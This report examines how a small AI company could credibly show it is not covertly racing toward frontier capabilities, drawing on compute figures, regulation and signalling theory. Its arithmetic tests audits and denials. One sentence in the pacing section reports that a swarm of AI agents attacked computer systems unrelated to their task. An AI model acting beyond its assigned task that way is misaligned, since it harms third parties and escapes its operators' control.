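# Costly signals a small AI developer can send to show it is not racing covertly

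## What a small developer has to prove, and to whom

Covert racing means secretly pursuing frontier capabilities as fast as possible while presenting the work as slower, narrower or safer. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. Most discussion of covert racing concerns states and large laboratories, but a company with a few dozen employees can now come under the same suspicion. An innocent company has trouble showing that it is innocent, because a guilty one would issue the same denial.

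A developer's denial that it is racing covertly is cheap talk: a statement that costs a benign developer and a racing one the same, usually nothing, and that nobody can check or enforce. A developer's type is what it privately is, here either benign or racing. A costly signal is an action that a racing developer would find more expensive, or less worthwhile, than a benign one would. Suppose a company lets an outside auditor read the usage logs of every chip it rents. A benign company loses some privacy and staff time, while a racing company loses the secret its plan depends on. Expense alone is not enough, since a lavish safety conference costs both types the same. Observers can test a signal formally by comparing how probable the evidence is from each type.

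In this report, a small developer is an AI company that has tens to a few hundred staff, rents most of its chips, and is below the size at which frontier AI laws impose their full duties. Its most closely watched resource is compute, the processing power used to build or run AI, which engineers measure in chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. The running example is an invented company with illustrative figures. It has 40 staff, sells no frontier product, and rents 2,048 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips together perform about 7 × 10^22 operations a day. A training run of 10^25 operations would occupy the whole cluster for about 143 days, and a run of 10^26 operations would take nearly four years.

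### Why small size no longer clears a company

A few years ago those numbers would have settled the matter, because training compute was a better guide to capability than it is now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms explain much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, which is eight months on the example company's chips, and a year later it would take forty days.

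The sixfold figure probably makes a small company look more capable than it is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and help substantially only in large training runs. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. The frontier is also advancing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before any later training, and found the error falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A company that cheaply matches last year's best models may therefore still be far behind the current ones.

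People disagree about how much the disclosure changes. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since dangerous training might soon fit on unmonitored clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods reduce the compute needed about threefold. If so, a copycat would still need about 10^26 operations.

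By Nesov's numbers, the example company would need nearly four years to secretly match even that model on the chips it admits to renting. This narrows the suspicion, but the company might still have other chips, do small-scale research and hand the results to someone with a larger cluster, or grow very quickly.

Headcount is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI systems now do part of the research. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The company used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

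Some startups have built their whole plan on this. Recursive employs about 25 people and makes AI designed to improve itself. The system proposes a change, runs the experiment, checks the result and picks the next one. Dina (2026) reported in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the company has committed about $410 million, roughly two-thirds of what it had raised, to one multi-year contract with Amazon Web Services. Its founder, Richard Socher, said "it's less about headcount and more about agent count". At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the same sum would pay for the example company's cluster for more than eleven years.

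Mirendil, a similar case, had about twenty researchers when *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) described its aim of building self-improving AI for open source developers. It released its first model in October. The company says one employee, working with AI agents, trained the model from scratch in three and a half months with under $10 million in compute (智东西, *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了*, 2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that budget would rent the example company's cluster for about 100 days.

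Recursive and Mirendil both announce what they are doing, so neither is racing covertly. But both began in stealth, the ordinary startup practice of keeping a product secret until launch. During those months, an outsider could not have distinguished either of them from a company that was racing covertly.

### What the law asks of small developers

Existing law does little to distinguish small developers that are racing covertly from those that are not. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against staff who warn of catastrophic risks. The heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk,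 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places its main duties on the largest developers, which must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union sets lower thresholds. The European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, whose provider must keep technical documentation, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

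The example company therefore has no frontier duties in California or New York. It could pass the lower European threshold in a day and a half of training and the upper one in five months, but most of the European duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and this company places none there.

The American compute threshold may change. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models. Since June, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a limit that might still exempt a firm of 40 people. For now, benign and racing companies of this size both file hardly any paperwork, so an observer cannot tell them apart by whether they obey the law.

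### Why an innocent company wants to be believed

Even a company with nothing to hide has reason to answer rumours that it is racing, because other labs may act on them. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote before the 2024 US election, argues that without convincing evidence of good behaviour, developers will cut corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of their caution. A lab that cannot rule out a hidden competitor may shorten its testing as insurance, even if no such competitor exists, and other labs that see it speeding up then have a reason to do the same. Brundage also expected that developers would find it easier to play safe when they knew others were doing so.

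Large labs probably don't set their schedules by what any single company of 40 people might be doing, but there are many such companies. Suppose a lab is watching thirty small developers and gives each an independent 2% chance of racing covertly. The chance that at least one is racing is then about 45%. If credible evidence lowered each developer's chance to 0.2%, the combined chance would fall to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small developer's reassurance is worth more when its peers offer it too, and why one company acting alone should not expect to calm anyone very much.

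The question has become more pressing because the industry spent the second half of 2026 discussing pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.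 In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made the more specific proposal of audited reports on what each company uses its compute for. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

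Nearly all of this concerns the largest companies. Those companies know that if they slow down, a small developer outside the arrangement will have more to gain from racing in secret.

### Five claims that somebody could check

"We are not racing covertly" is too broad to verify. It has to become a set of claims about particular facts, and five of them cover most of what a suspicious observer has in mind:

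1. The company has no undeclared compute.
2. It uses its declared compute as it says it does.
3. It has no hidden model far ahead of the ones it has published.
4. It passes nothing secretly to a larger lab or to a state.
5. If it changed course, others would see the change in time to respond.

If any one of the claims behind a developer's assertion that it is not racing is false, the whole assertion fails. A racing company will therefore offer plenty of evidence for the claims that are true of it, and an observer should look most closely at the claims it leaves unsupported.

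Undeclared compute raises what arms-control specialists would call the completeness problem. Even if a developer can show that everything in its declaration is true, it is difficult to show that the declaration leaves nothing out. The example company's cloud provider can confirm that the company rents 2,048 chips from it, but not that the company rents nothing elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary or an investor's account.

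The difficulty with declaring compute is defining which work counts as capabilities R&D. The term means research, experiments and training that make models more capable, as distinct from safety research or serving customers, but much work fits both categories. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that does advance capabilities. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a giant company but fits a small developer less well, because a small developer's most valuable research may consist of experiments that use little compute and matter only when somebody repeats them on a large cluster.

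The claim about hidden models needs the words "far ahead", because it is normal for developers to have unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart from Anthropic that includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, the latest of which scored well above the company's best public model. It would be unfair to expect the example company to have no unreleased models, but it can state how far they are ahead of its public ones and how long that gap usually lasts. If its statements about compute are complete and true, they also limit what it could have trained in secret, though it might still have obtained a strong model from someone else.

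Secret transfers leave the least evidence. An algorithmic idea may fit in a few pages of text, and its recipient can test it on chips that appear nowhere in the small company's records, so even accurate compute records can't rule out a transfer. For a firm that cannot afford a frontier training run, this is perhaps the most plausible way to take part in a race.

The last claim is about the future, so inspecting present facts cannot establish it. Whether it holds depends on what "in time" means. Mirendil's announcements of a $200 million funding round and a $1 billion round came 141 days apart, by 智东西's count, and it signed a cloud contract worth more than $100 million in between. If an auditor renews an assurance only once a year, it could be badly out of date before the next visit.

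Brundage's definition of benignness is a useful comparison, because it asks for more in some respects and less in others. To call a developer benign in Brundage's sense, outsiders must have high confidence in four things:

- The developer will not accidentally cause catastrophic harm, enable others to cause it, or have security so lax that thieves could take its technology and cause it.
- Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
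- Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the restrictions on that use, are complete and accurate.
- It is not planning to harm others intentionally, and if that changed there would be visible signs far enough in advance for others to act.

The phrase "complete and accurate" in Brundage's definition requires much the same thing as the claims about compute and hidden models, and both lists include a nearly identical demand for advance warning. They differ on safety and speed. A company could satisfy all five claims about racing and still fail Brundage's definition because of poor security, since a stolen model does as much damage as one handed over on purpose. A company that raced in secret with excellent safeguards and no wish to hurt anyone would probably fail the definition too, but only because it had misdescribed its work. The five claims focus on that deception,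 which is what observers suspect. "Benign" here means only that a developer is not racing covertly, so an observer who also wants assurance about safety has to ask for it separately.

Brundage also excludes economic harm from the definition. A rival that fears losing customers to a better product may have a real grievance, but evidence of benignness could not resolve it.

### Who has to be convinced

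Rival labs want to know whether they can safely take their time, so they care most about whether the developer has a hidden model and whether they would be warned if it changed course. They worry about undeclared compute mainly because it makes a hidden model possible. Without the developer's help, they can see published models and papers, job advertisements, funding announcements and the departures of their own staff. According to Wright, two of Mirendil's founders left Anthropic in January 2026, five months before the company appeared in public. Anthropic knew they had left, but their departure alone did not show what they were building.

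A company also risks the most when it shows its work to rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI can survive that loss, but a company of 40 people whose main asset is one good idea may not. Brundage suggested neutral auditors, who could vouch for a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it. Some such arrangement seems almost unavoidable for small developers facing large rivals.

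Safety researchers have less to lose commercially and usually want more detail. They care most about the claims on declared compute and hidden models, because a safety report on a published model is of limited interest if the company is putting its real effort into another. They can test whatever the company releases, read its papers and talk to acquaintances on its staff, but they cannot see its logs. Outsiders have had little information even about the largest labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside them and offers three figures to address this: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A small developer could report all three, but they would not be credible signals until someone independent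 checked them.

Governments worry most about secret transfers, above all to a foreign state, and about undeclared compute. Within their own borders, only they can question employees under oath and order cloud companies and banks to hand over records. It is less certain that they would use these powers on a company too small for the reporting laws. Brundage described the US agency responsible for tracking illicit chip use overseas as having a very small budget, with journalists partly filling the gap. He proposed paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example by revealing a secret data centre built from black-market chips or a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors.

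If a government vouches for a developer but could also be receiving its results, foreign rivals have little reason to accept the assurance, even if it rests on a thorough inspection.

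## Testing whether a signal is credible

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard model of a costly signal in a 1973 paper on job markets. In his model, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. Studying is assumed to make nobody more productive, but it takes able people less effort than it takes others. At some wages, a degree is therefore worth the effort only for able people, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability.

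A signal separates when only one type sends it. It pools when both types send it, and then an observer learns nothing from it. For a developer under suspicion, separation requires that the signal cost a benign company less than that company would gain from being trusted, and cost a racing company more than it would gain. If C is the cost of the signal and B is the benefit of being trusted, the condition is:

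C(benign) < B(benign) and C(racing) > B(racing)

### The condition in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that trust is worth $10 million to the example company, perhaps because a larger lab would then share its safety tools and investors would stop worrying about an investigation. An outside audit would cost the company $1 million in fees and staff time if the company is benign, but $20 million if it is racing, because the auditors might well find the hidden project. Accepting the audit would leave a benign company $9 million better off and a racing one $10 million worse off, so only the benign company would accept.

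Now suppose the company instead spends $5 million on something conspicuous and useless. A company that is racing covertly and one that is not would both still come out $5 million ahead, so both would do it. If the amount rose to $12 million, neither would. No amount separates them, because a dollar is worth the same to both and both want trust equally.

A racing company may be more willing than a benign one to burn money for trust, since its plan depends on others leaving it alone until its model is ready. If trust is worth $25 million to a racing company and $10 million to a benign one, only the racing company would burn $12 million, and an observer who took this as proof of innocence would be wrong. The audit also no longer separates the two, since a racing company would pay $20 million for trust worth $25 million.

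| Net gain in millions of dollars | Benign, trust worth 10 | Racing, trust worth 10 | Racing, trust worth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the audit | +9 | −10 | +5 |
| Burn $5 million | +5 | +5 | +20 |
| Burn $12 million | −2 | −2 | +13 |

The racing company's $20 million cost depends on how good the audit is. Suppose discovery would cost it $38 million, including the ruined project and the trust it would fail to win, and the auditors have a 50% chance of finding the project. Its expected loss is then $19 million, plus the $1 million in fees that a benign company also pays. If the company negotiates limits that cut the auditors' chance to 20%, its expected cost drops to $8.6 million, and it would accept the audit if trust is worth $10 million. It would break even if the auditors had about a 24% chance. Changing the terms of an inspection can therefore turn a separating signal into a pooling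 one, even if a benign company pays the same amount.

Political scientists have studied this problem because governments also have to convince each other of things they have reason to lie about. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a credible signal need not cost an honest sender anything. Governments seem to avoid signals that work only by wasting resources. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states would rather spend the resources on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war. A small developer has even less money to waste, and its best signals are probably those that cost it little because it has nothing to hide.

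### When words are enough

Cheap talk carries information when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, a sender knows a number, the receiver acts on the sender's report of it, and the two disagree somewhat about the best action. Because the sender would always shade an exact report in its own favour, it can credibly report only a rough range, and the ranges get wider as the disagreement grows.

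Suppose a company privately knows how risky its new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants a safety institute to treat it as 0.05 less risky than it is. In the standard version of the Crawford and Sobel model, the company can credibly report at most three grades of risk: "low" for values up to about 0.53, "medium" from there to about 0.87, and "high" above that. The low grade is the widest because the institute knows the company wants to understate the risk. If the disagreement reaches 0.25, no grades are credible and the institute should ignore the company's reports.

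On the question of covert racing, the interests of a developer and its observers conflict completely, because the developer wants to be thought benign whether or not it is racing. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment with the same structure. A ball is drawn from an urn holding two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender wins $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. If the sender can say anything, it will always say "red", so a sensible receiver ignores the message and guesses blue. Game theorists call this outcome babbling.

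A specific statement can be more than cheap talk if a contract or a regulator punishes false statements. For example, a developer that says "We rent 2,048 chips from one provider and none elsewhere" risks a penalty if this turns out to be false. "We take safety seriously" doesn't carry that risk because it is too vague to turn out false in any way that matters.

Statements of principle are one form of what Rosenstock (2023) calls beneficence signalling, which is all the ways AI developers convey that their work is good for society. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* points out a further weakness of these statements, which is that they may honestly report their writers' intentions and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do. An observer who meets the founders and finds them sincere learns something about the founders, but much less about how the company will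 act after two years of pressure from investors.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. For Jervis, a signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared convention, such as a diplomatic note, and a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is inherently connected to what the sender can do or intends to do. A company's press release about its modest ambitions is a signal, but its cloud bill is an index, because a large training run has to appear on somebody's bill. What economists call a costly signal is often closer to Jervis's index.

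Rosenstock makes a similar distinction with examples from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that jumps high when it sees a predator shows an agility that a slow gazelle could hardly imitate. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can be brightly coloured too, and the more of them there are, the less a predator learns from the colour. Rosenstock argues that cost and difficulty of faking are two ways of looking at the same thing, since either discourages dishonesty. In earlier work with Cailin O'Connor, Rosenstock modelled players who could apologise after betraying a partner. Cooperation could evolve if apologies were costly or hard to fake, provided that the players met repeatedly and some of them risked trusting an apology.

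An index can lose its value once people start relying on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If rivals judge a company's plans by its job advertisements, a racing company can advertise only for safety staff and recruit others through personal contacts. To guard against this, Rosenstock suggests using several kinds of evidence and preferring those that are hard to optimise for.

True statements can also mislead. Rosenstock notes that technology companies commonly publicise a good score on one measure and leave out poor scores on related ones, and that most people regard this as ordinary business. Companies may also pass their claims through academic or government channels, which makes commercial messages look disinterested. A small developer could do both by publishing an entirely accurate paper on its safety work with university co-authors, while never mentioning a training run under way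 at the same company.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

James Fearon, writing about foreign policy in 1997, divided costly signals into two kinds, sinking costs and tying hands. A sender sinks costs by giving something up now, whatever happens later, and ties its hands by arranging to lose something only if it breaks its word. A government that mobilises troops sinks costs, while a leader who makes a public threat ties their own hands, because voters may punish them for backing down.

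Fearon's sunk costs come first and are unconditional, while his tied-hands costs come later and depend on what the sender does. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost by combining these properties differently. Instalment costs come later but are unconditional, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come first, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would. For example, President Kennedy moved military families out of the base at Guantanamo before the Cuban Missile Crisis reached its peak. The evacuation made the threat of war easier to believe because it would have made a war less costly, though it did not improve American chances in a battle.

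The research centre CSET has applied the same four categories to AI policy, and they also fit a small company's options:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Condition | Example for a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a secure room where auditors can read its logs |
| Tied hands | Later | Only if it breaks its word | A contract under which a lender can recall its loan after an undeclared training run |
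| Instalment | Later | None | A two-year retainer for an outside auditor |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit that a third party returns after two years of clean inspections |

Tying hands seems to cost a benign company least, because a company that keeps its word never pays the penalty. But the penalty matters only if the company will be able to pay it. A firm of 40 people that signs a contract with a $50 million penalty may have far less than that when the penalty is due, and its owners usually aren't liable for its debts. A deposit avoids this problem because the company has already handed over the money. Quek points out that a sender paying in instalments may stop, so it also needs to tie its hands to make the instalments believable.

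Yoder argues that reassurance is harder to signal than a threat, and two of the reasons apply directly to startups. First, a weak state that expects to become strong has a strong reason to behave well until then, so its good behaviour now is poor evidence of how it will behave later. A startup that hopes to grow tenfold is in the same position. Second, senders with bad intentions prefer to cooperate on issues the receiver cares little about and let the receiver draw wider conclusions. A company that shares its safety datasets freely but is vague about its compute may be doing this, or its datasets may simply be easy to share.

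Yoder also finds that most reassurance signals in the literature are costly for honest senders. A country that disarms to prove it is peaceful becomes easier for third parties to attack. Likewise, a small developer that opens its research to one rival may lose that research to another, even if the first rival does nothing wrong.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's categories to the larger question of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems. In the power shift problem, a cost that looks large today may be trivial next to what the sender could gain once it has the technology. In the type shift problem, the sender's intentions change, either because different people take charge or because the same people change their minds, so a promise that was honest when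 made can still be broken.

A company faces both problems. Suppose breaking a promise not to race would be worth $10 million to the example company today, and it puts up a $12 million bond. If its researchers then find a method that makes racing worth $100 million, the bond no longer deters it from racing. If the founders sell the company, the buyer may not share their intentions. Patell and Guest add that the task is easier when observers are unsure whether the danger is real, because they need less reassurance. That probably helps small developers, since most observers doubt that a company of 40 people could reach the frontier.

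### Building trust from a low start

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied what two parties can do if each already suspects the other. In his models, published in 2000 and 2005 and applied to cases such as the Soviet Union's unilateral military cuts, the two sides meet twice and each time choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, while a hostile player prefers exploiting. Both types suffer equally if the other side exploits them. If too little is at stake in the first round, a hostile player cooperates to set up a bigger betrayal later, and if too much is at stake, a benign player is afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that, however little trust there is at the start, there is always a range of stakes between these extremes in which only benign players cooperate.

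In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) turned the model into a laboratory game with real money. In the second round, a benign player received $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for defecting while the other player cooperated, 33 cents when both defected, and nothing for cooperating while the other player defected. A hostile player instead received 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting while the other player cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by a factor that the experimenters varied from 0.2 to 2.

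We can calculate the range directly from these payoffs. Let *t* be the initial probability that the other player is benign and *a* the factor that scales the first round.

1. A hostile player who poses as benign gives up *a*/3 dollars in the first round, whatever the other player does. In return, it gains two-thirds of a dollar in the second round if the other player turns out to be benign. Posing is therefore a bad deal when *a* is greater than 2*t*.
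2. A benign player who cooperates first gains *a*/3 if the other player is benign and loses *a*/3 if not. It also gains two-thirds of a dollar in the second round if the other player is benign. When *t* is below one half, cooperating is worth the risk as long as *a* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

At a one-third chance that the other player is benign, the first round should be worth between two-thirds of the second and twice the second. At a 10% chance, it has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the second, which is a narrow range. At an 80% chance, benign players always cooperate, but the first round has to be worth at least 1.6 times the second for hostile players to stop cooperating in it. A rival that is already fairly sure the example company is benign would therefore learn almost nothing from a small friendly exchange.

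Yoder and Haynes collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Cooperating in the first round was a more credible signal when that round's stakes were higher. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice the second. Trust between benign pairs was easiest to establish at intermediate stakes, as Kydd expected. But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to reach mutual cooperation 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

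Kydd's result is therefore more useful for choosing a first step than for predicting success. The example company might let a suspicious lab inspect the log of one finished training run in exchange for one of the lab's unpublished safety tests. If that goes well, the company could move on to sharing current work. The experiment suggests that the company should expect some honest offers to fail.

### What silence means

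In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies that can prove something good about themselves might all end up doing so. Imagine five developers that spend 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their compute on capabilities R&D. Observers want the figure to be low, and each company can prove its own figure at no cost. If none of them does, observers assume the average, 50%, so the companies at 10% and 30% gain by disclosing. The average of the silent companies is then 70%, so the company at 50% discloses too. That raises the average to 80%, and the company at 70% discloses. Only the company at 90% stays silent, and observers can infer from its silence that it has the highest figure.

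This process is called unravelling, and it also happens in the urn game. If the sender can show the ball or say nothing, but cannot lie about it, the sender will always show the ball if it is red, so a receiver who hears nothing can conclude that the ball is blue.

Unravelling requires that the evidence be verifiable, that observers know the company has it, and that disclosing it be only a small burden. The last condition often fails for small companies. A $1 million audit may be a minor expense for a large lab but equal several months of salaries at a startup, and some startups cannot open their logs without breaking contracts with customers. When honest companies also have reasons to stay silent, a racing company can stay silent without standing out.

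Companies can also avoid a question without refusing to answer it. In a sender-receiver experiment on conflicts of interest, *Deceptive Communication* found that people preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. A developer that will not lie about its chips may still report only the number it rents from its main provider. Observers should therefore ask narrow questions that have a complete answer, and treat a reply to a different question as no answer.

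### The observer's arithmetic

An observer can measure how credible a signal is with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a benign developer is to send the signal than a racing one is. The observer multiplies the prior odds that the developer is benign by this ratio to get the updated odds.

Suppose the observer begins with a 20% suspicion that the example company is racing (odds of 4 to 1 that it is benign), and the company denies it. Perhaps 95% of benign companies would issue such a denial, and so would 90% of racing ones. A denial is then only about 1.06 times as likely from a benign company as from a racing one, so suspicion falls from 20% to 19%. The observer would learn more from a refusal to deny it. Racing companies are twice as likely to refuse (10% versus 5%), so suspicion would rise to 33%.

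Now suppose the company agrees to an audit that 90% of benign companies and 15% of racing ones would accept. The ratio is 6, so the odds that the company is benign become 24 to 1 and the suspicion falls to 4%. If the company refuses, suspicion rises to 68%. The same pressure drives unravelling. It is much weaker if half of benign companies refuse because they cannot afford the audit, since a refusal then raises suspicion only to about 30%. Acceptance also becomes weaker evidence, because fewer benign companies accept.

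| What the observer sees | Chance from a benign company | Chance from a racing company | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 19% |
| Audit accepted | 90% | 15% | 6 | 4% |
| Audit refused | 10% | 85% | 0.12 | 68% |
| Audit accepted, half of benign companies cannot afford it | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Audit refused, half of benign companies cannot afford it | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 30% |

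The probabilities of covert racing after acceptance and refusal must average to the original estimate. In the first version of the audit, three-quarters of companies accept and end up with a 4% probability, and a quarter refuse and end up with 68%, which averages to the original 20%. If taking a test lowers suspicion, declining it must therefore raise suspicion, so anyone who proposes such a test should make sure honest companies can take it. If rivals or a government paid for small developers' audits, refusal would again be strong evidence of covert racing, and the funding would provide information even about companies that never applied for it.

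The percentages are guesses, and the result is especially sensitive to the share of racing companies that would accept the audit, so an observer should spend most of their effort on estimating what a racing company would do. If 45% would accept rather than 15%, perhaps because they expect to deceive the auditors, the ratio falls to 2 and acceptance leaves a suspicion of 11%. The starting suspicion matters too. The same acceptance that lowers one observer's suspicion from 20% to 4% lowers another's from 50% to 14%, so two reasonable people can disagree about a company after seeing the same evidence.

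Passing an audit is further evidence, separate from agreeing to one. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often the auditors would miss a hidden project.

### Whether people read signals this way

All of this assumes that observers reason as the theory predicts. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested that assumption in three controlled experiments about threats. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, which made them more willing to carry out a threat, and let senders pay a sunk cost to back the threat up. The cost was low, but high enough that in theory only resolved senders should have paid it. Senders behaved largely as expected, with resolved senders paying more often, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the payment as with it. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in an online sample and 56% in a sample from the Massachusetts Institute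 of Technology.

A small developer could send a costly signal that does separate benign companies from racing ones, and its audience might still not notice.

Larger costs seem to make a signal more credible. In December 2017, Quek ran a later set of experiments in which 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory. The experiments varied the kind of cost and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

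| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost added no more credibility than no cost. This agrees with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. Only reducible costs added credibility at both levels, and the high instalment cost was not clearly better than no cost. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable. With no cost, all four signals are equivalent, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions must have affected the ratings considerably.

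The pattern for tied-hands signals is also unsettled. In other experiments that Quek presented at the Australian National University, credibility followed an S-shaped curve as sunk costs rose, both in China and in the original sample. Tied-hands signals, however, began to gain credibility even at low cost.

Experienced decision makers respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Israeli Knesset. Sinking costs and tying hands both affected how resolved they judged a country to be, and the public responded to both as well. But the leaders differed considerably in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, accounted for the differences. Safety researchers may split in a similar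 way, with those who generally distrust AI companies discounting an audit that their colleagues find convincing.

People can also trust a signal more than they should because it took effort to send. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people send promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not say they believed the more laborious promises were more reliable. A racing company could exploit this tendency by spending months on a transparency report that revealed nothing it wanted to hide.

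Some evidence even favours free talk. In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros compared free and costly messages in a game where two players could gain by coordinating. Cooperative players used free messages more often, and because some people keep their promises even when nothing forces them to, these players reached the good outcome more often than when messages cost money. Both players could gain from honesty in this game, so the result applies more readily to two benign companies that want to coordinate than to one company that denies racing.

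Most of these experiments concern threats, and their participants had no technical knowledge of the sender. A rival lab's security team would probably think harder about an audit than an online volunteer thinks about a hypothetical border dispute. Still, a developer should not rely on its audience to work out the logic. It can explain why the signal would be hard for a racing company to send and give observers the details they need to check that explanation.

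### Questions to ask about any proposed signal

1. Which of the five claims about covert racing does the signal support, and which does it leave open?
2. What would the signal cost a racing developer, and how much would that developer gain from being believed?
3. Could a racing developer send the signal and keep racing? What is the chance that somebody would catch it?
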